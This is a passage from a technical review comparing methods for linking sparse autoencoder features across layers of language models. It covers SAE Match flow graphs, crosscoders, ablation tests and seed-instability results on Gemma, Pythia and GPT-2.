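What counts as high or low varies by layer. Repeating the search layer by layer produces a flow graph, a chain of residual-stream features together with the MLP and attention features that seem to have contributed to them.

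One of these graphs starts from a feature for particle physics and the Standard Model at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B and traces it back to layer 0. From layer 8 to layer 16, the feature descriptions are about particle physics, quarks and bosons, and the links through the residual stream are strong. At layer 17, the best match in the previous residual stream has a cosine similarity of only 0.48, while an MLP feature for gauge theories reaches 0.79. After that, the descriptions shift from measurements towards theory. Laptev and colleagues interpret this as the MLP adding theoretical content to an existing feature.

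The earlier part of the graph is less convincing. The layer-7 feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with its match in the previous residual stream, but 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and classification. The researchers class it as processed, though by their own table of cases it could equally be newborn. Further back, the path goes through a feature for dark matter experiments and ends at layer 0 with one for neglect or care in family relationships. A nearest-neighbour search, like a permutation, always returns a match, so the path continues past the point where the concept began. In a later experiment, the researchers cut each graph where the residual cosine fell below 0.5, which would cut this one at layers 7 and 17.

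### Removing the predecessor

A flow graph only records which features have similar directions, so Laptev and colleagues tested whether the predecessors affect the computation. They picked active features at layers 6, 12 and 18, subtracted the predecessor's contribution from the hidden state, reran the layer and checked whether the later feature became inactive. They compared four choices of what to remove: the partner given by a permutation, the feature with the highest cosine similarity, the top five by that measure, and one of those five chosen at random.

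Removing the most similar feature switched off the successor far more often than removing the random choice, so the closest match gives information about causes as well as meaning. The analysis covers the cosine-based choices and includes no conclusion about how well the permutation did. In a separate test that used matches between layers 14 and 15 to predict hidden states, cosine matching explained more variance than the permutations, and folding had almost no effect on finding the permutation unless the encoder bias was included.

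Inherited features pass the removal test partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Subtracting a direction before a layer therefore also removes it after that layer, unless the blocks add it back. A later feature that detects the same direction then receives a weaker signal. The test still confirms that the signal came through the stream and that the layer did not compute it itself.

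In the same experiments, when several predecessors were active, switching off the successor usually required removing all of them. In a wider survey of active features on four datasets, the largest group had no active predecessor among the matches. Laptev and colleagues suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors caused this. Inherited features were more common in later layers, which fits SAE Match's better results there. The researchers also used flow graphs for steering (changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening features). They suppressed a theme more effectively by acting on its features in several layers than by acting on the initial set alone.

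### Similar directions and causes

Droste and colleagues searched for strong effects between features and then checked how similar the features were, the reverse of finding similar features and testing whether one affects the other. They analyzed features in triples, each consisting of a feature $s$ in the residual stream before a layer, a feature $u$ in the layer's MLP output, and a target feature $t$ in the stream after it.

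They first ran 20 million tokens through Pythia 160M and collected triples between layers 7 and 8 in which $s$ and $u$ together predicted $t$ better than expected from their separate effects. For each of the 262,735 triples that passed their filters, they removed $u$'s contribution on tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active. They counted the effect as strong if $t$'s activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations, and 38,125 triples met this threshold.

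In 88.0% of these strong transitions, the decoder vectors of $s$ and $u$ both had a cosine below 0.7 with that of $t$. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. A partial check on Gemma 3 4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22, gave a weaker result. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of its strong transitions and below 0.4 in 18.9%.

High similarity was nonetheless a good sign of a causal link. In Pythia, removing $u$ had a strong effect in 70.2% of the triples where $u$ and $t$ had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples tested. Cosine matching still misses most causal links.

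The geometry makes this unsurprising. A target feature activates when the whole hidden state moves far enough in the direction its encoder detects, and several features can each supply part of that movement. If $n$ perpendicular contributions of equal size add up to the target direction, each has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with it, or 0.5 for four contributions. An MLP can also respond to one direction by writing a completely different one. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues measured the MLP feature $u$ after removing $s$ and found a strong effect in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. The earlier feature can therefore help produce the target through the MLP even if their decoder vectors have almost nothing in common.

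Weights are seriously limited as a way to trace how a model makes its features. A flow graph may show only the contributor that resembles the result, and an SAE Match path does not include MLP or attention features.

It does not follow that features fail to persist. Droste and colleagues selected their candidates for change. For each token they kept only the triples with the largest values of

$$\lvert z_s \cdot z_u \cdot \Delta z_t \rvert ,$$

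where $z_s$ and $z_u$ are activations and $\Delta z_t$ is the change that the MLP causes in the target's activation. If a feature passes through the layer and the MLP leaves it alone, $\Delta z_t$ is zero and its triples drop to the bottom of the ranking. The 88.0% is thus a share of the strong MLP effects they found, and one target feature can appear in many of them. It is not the share of features without a similar predecessor. A concept can keep its direction for five layers, as the SAE Match results suggest, while the features that first produced it point somewhere else.

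## Crosscoders compared with matching after training

About two weeks after SAE Match appeared, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a preliminary research update describing a different way to link features between layers. They trained one dictionary, which they called a crosscoder, on many layers at once, so the features are linked during training.

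### One activation, many decoder vectors

Let $x^l$ be the hidden state at layer $l$. A crosscoder computes a single set of activations from all the layers, then reconstructs each layer with its own decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^l + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^l = W^l_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b^l_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Feature $i$ therefore has one activation $f_i$ per token, but a separate decoder vector $d_i^l$ for each layer. Training minimises

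$$\sum_l \lVert x^l - \hat{x}^l \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

If a feature has an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 at three layers, its penalty is $3\lambda$, the same as for three copies of the feature in three separate SAEs. Sharing the feature between layers doesn't reduce the penalty, but it frees two places in the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues used this form of the penalty partly to compare the loss with that of separate SAEs.

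Crosscoders also avoid the scale problem that parameter folding addresses, because each feature has a single activation shared across layers. Rescaling a feature changes all its decoder vectors by the same factor, so their relative lengths can indicate where in the model the feature is strong.

### Similar weights or the same inputs

SAE Match treats two features as the same if their weights are similar. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs between the layers.

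Suvorikova and colleagues derived a result that connects the two ideas for SAEs trained at the same place in a model. If the rest of the model is linear, the similarity of two features' effects on the output is the similarity of their activations multiplied by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors after the model has transformed them. Features that are never active together therefore can't have similar effects, even if their decoder vectors are identical. Similar activity isn't enough either, because a crosscoder could merge two different concepts that usually occur on the same tokens, one in an early layer and the other in a later one.

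The crosscoder's definition matters most for features that change direction. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features are strongest at one layer and fade before and after it, often gradually. The features' decoder vectors were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept a fairly stable direction, while others changed direction rapidly but persisted through the whole model.

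MLPs may cause some of this drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on both the residual stream before an MLP and that MLP's output. For features present in both places, the two decoder vectors were only weakly similar on average. The researchers suggested that MLPs pass many features on, changing only their direction.

Chained matches can follow a feature whose direction changes slowly across layers, but if the direction changes quickly, the solver may pair the feature with an unrelated one. Failure to match a feature by its weights therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the concept.

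### What each method costs

If the SAEs already exist, SAE Match needs only an assignment solver, whereas a crosscoder has to be trained on the hidden states of every layer. Training a crosscoder with $F$ features on $L$ layers takes as much compute as training $L$ separate SAEs with $F$ features each. A crosscoder with 16,384 features for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take as much compute to train as 26 SAEs with a total of 425,984 features.

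Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it didn't need up to 18 copies of a concept that persists across layers. But at large budgets, it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

The crosscoder was clearly better at describing the whole model at once. A concept present at all 18 layers counts as one active feature in a crosscoder but as 18 in separate SAEs. Limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers did no better than a smaller full crosscoder with the same compute.

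### Weaknesses and repairs

Later work found that crosscoder features span fewer layers than their decoder vectors suggest. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. They set one layer's hidden state to zero at the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change $S^l$ in a feature's activation. They then computed

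$$c = \frac{\sum_l S^l}{\max_l S^l},$$

which is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. For Pythia 410M, the average was about 2. The same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7.

The loss allows a feature to read from one layer and still write to all eight. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Lindsey and colleagues deliberately built a variant in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, and found it promising for tracing circuits. But at a layer the feature doesn't read from, its decoder vector only reflects what tends to be present when the feature is active. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from different concepts that occur together.

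Demou and colleagues added factorisation, which builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, and masking, which hides each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5% during training. The probing score in the table measures how well features identify the right class, and is an average F1 over six classification tasks.

| Dictionary | Squared error, Gemma 2 2B | Probing score, Gemma 2 2B | Probing score, Pythia 410M | Layers a feature depends on ($c$), Pythia 410M |
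|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1.58 | 64.8 | 65.0 | – |
| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 | 47.4 | about 2 |
| Factorised | 2.03 | 81.9 | 74.3 | about 2 |
| Factorised and masked | 2.07 | 73.0 | 68.1 | about 4 |

Only both changes together made features depend on more layers. The best probing scores came from factorisation alone, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from features that span more layers. The separate SAEs presumably had 16,384 features for each layer, compared with 16,384 in total for the crosscoder. If so, the standard crosscoder's higher error is consistent with the 2024 finding that crosscoders do worse at equal compute. Each result comes from a single training run.

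Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer and train the links between them, so that the active features at one layer predict the feature activations at the next. Training starts at the last layer and works backwards, and takes about 1.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs.

The researchers measured how focused the links were by taking the inner product of each feature's decoder vector with every encoder vector at the next layer. In GPT-2 small, the five strongest links held 50% of the total absolute weight with the new method, compared with 35% for crosscoders and 21% for separate SAEs. The researchers acknowledge that this measure overlaps with their training objective. It also suits crosscoders poorly, because a crosscoder links layers by sharing a feature's activation, which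 the measure ignores. Their steering tests are more independent. The new method did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, although this supports the usefulness of the features more than the accuracy of the links.

### How much of a mismatch comes from training

Lindsey and colleagues accepted that, in theory, researchers could group the features of separate SAEs after training, for example by how similar their activations are. They expected this to be difficult in practice because SAE training is random. SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds are a good test of this, since no change between layers can explain a mismatch.

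When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no close counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were still interpretable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, co-written by some of the SAE Match researchers, reports less instability. Across 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, a feature had on average a 75% chance of a close counterpart in another SAE. The paper compared only decoder vectors, a more lenient test than that of Paulo and Belrose, who also required similar encoder vectors. About 10% of features almost never reappeared, but for JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, the figure was 3 to 5%.

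The same study found that the features with matches in the next layer were mostly stable ones. A feature without a good match there is therefore more likely than others to be missing from a different training run.

An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. The researchers generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the data always contained the same 20. An SAE can divide such a plane in many ways, and the seed affects which one it learns. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different seeds covered similar subspaces. So a feature may go unmatched because the SAEs divided a subspace differently, even if the model did not change.

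One-to-one matching can't recognise this, because a feature that combines several decoder vectors of the other SAE may not closely resemble any one of them. A sparse map allows for such combinations. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the decoder matrices of two SAEs, it looks for a matrix $M$ with few non-zero entries such that

$$D_A \approx D_B M .$$

One-to-one matching is the special case in which $M$ is a permutation matrix.

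In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested sparse maps on SAEs trained with different seeds on two adjacent layers of Pythia 70M. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next, and Li tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's. Sparse maps recovered 57% of the graph by squared error, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. Only 20% of decoder vectors could be fitted with a single partner.

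Some of the remaining difference came from the cutoff that decides which features are active. For the active features of one seed, the maps recovered 85% of the graph when they could use every feature of the other seed, but 47% when they could use only its active ones. Most of the loss involved features just below the cutoff.

Combining features was much less useful in a stricter test on image models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) removed a feature, separately removed its one-to-one match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when the matches were shuffled.

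Every pair that passed in these three settings had cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors, but in one setting 208 of 512 such pairs still failed. Each setting also had 544 to 2,048 weaker matches, and a fitted combination of all the features in the other SAE worked for at most 11 of them. A combination may reproduce a feature's direction without being active on the same inputs.

The Gemma Scope SAEs also share a random seed, which could make their weights similar for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the decoder vectors of a small SAE still had a cosine of 0.895 with their random starting values after training. If two such SAEs started from the same values, their paired vectors would have a cosine of about 0.80 even if training moved them in unrelated directions. The Gemma Scope vectors probably moved much further, since Balagansky and colleagues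 found high errors when they paired features by number, but some of the similarity may remain.

Crosscoders are presumably sensitive to the random seed as well, so a different seed may give a different dictionary. But all layers within one crosscoder share that dictionary, so random differences between separately trained SAEs can't break the links between layers.

### Choosing a method

No published work appears to compare SAE Match with a crosscoder on the same model. Demou and colleagues cite SAE Match but don't test it, and Kaneko and colleagues don't use it as a baseline.

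The closest comparison is between models instead of layers. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary jointly on four language models. The activations of its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate SAEs matched after training. This supports joint training, but the training objective itself encouraged the models to agree. The separate SAEs were also matched by their activations, so the result doesn't test matching by weights.

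If researchers already have an SAE for each layer and want to follow a feature over a few later layers, starting with SAE Match takes less compute than training a crosscoder. It gives candidate links that they can then check against activations. A crosscoder is better suited to following a concept whose direction changes, or to describing many layers with few features. Its users should check which layers a feature reads from, because the lengths of the decoder vectors can be misleading. Finding out what causes a feature requires combining either method with interventions on the model.

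Neither method alone can show that a concept disappears between two layers. A useful control is to train a second SAE on the first layer with a different seed. If a feature has a close partner in that SAE but none in the next layer, the difference between layers is a more plausible cause of the mismatch than the randomness of training.
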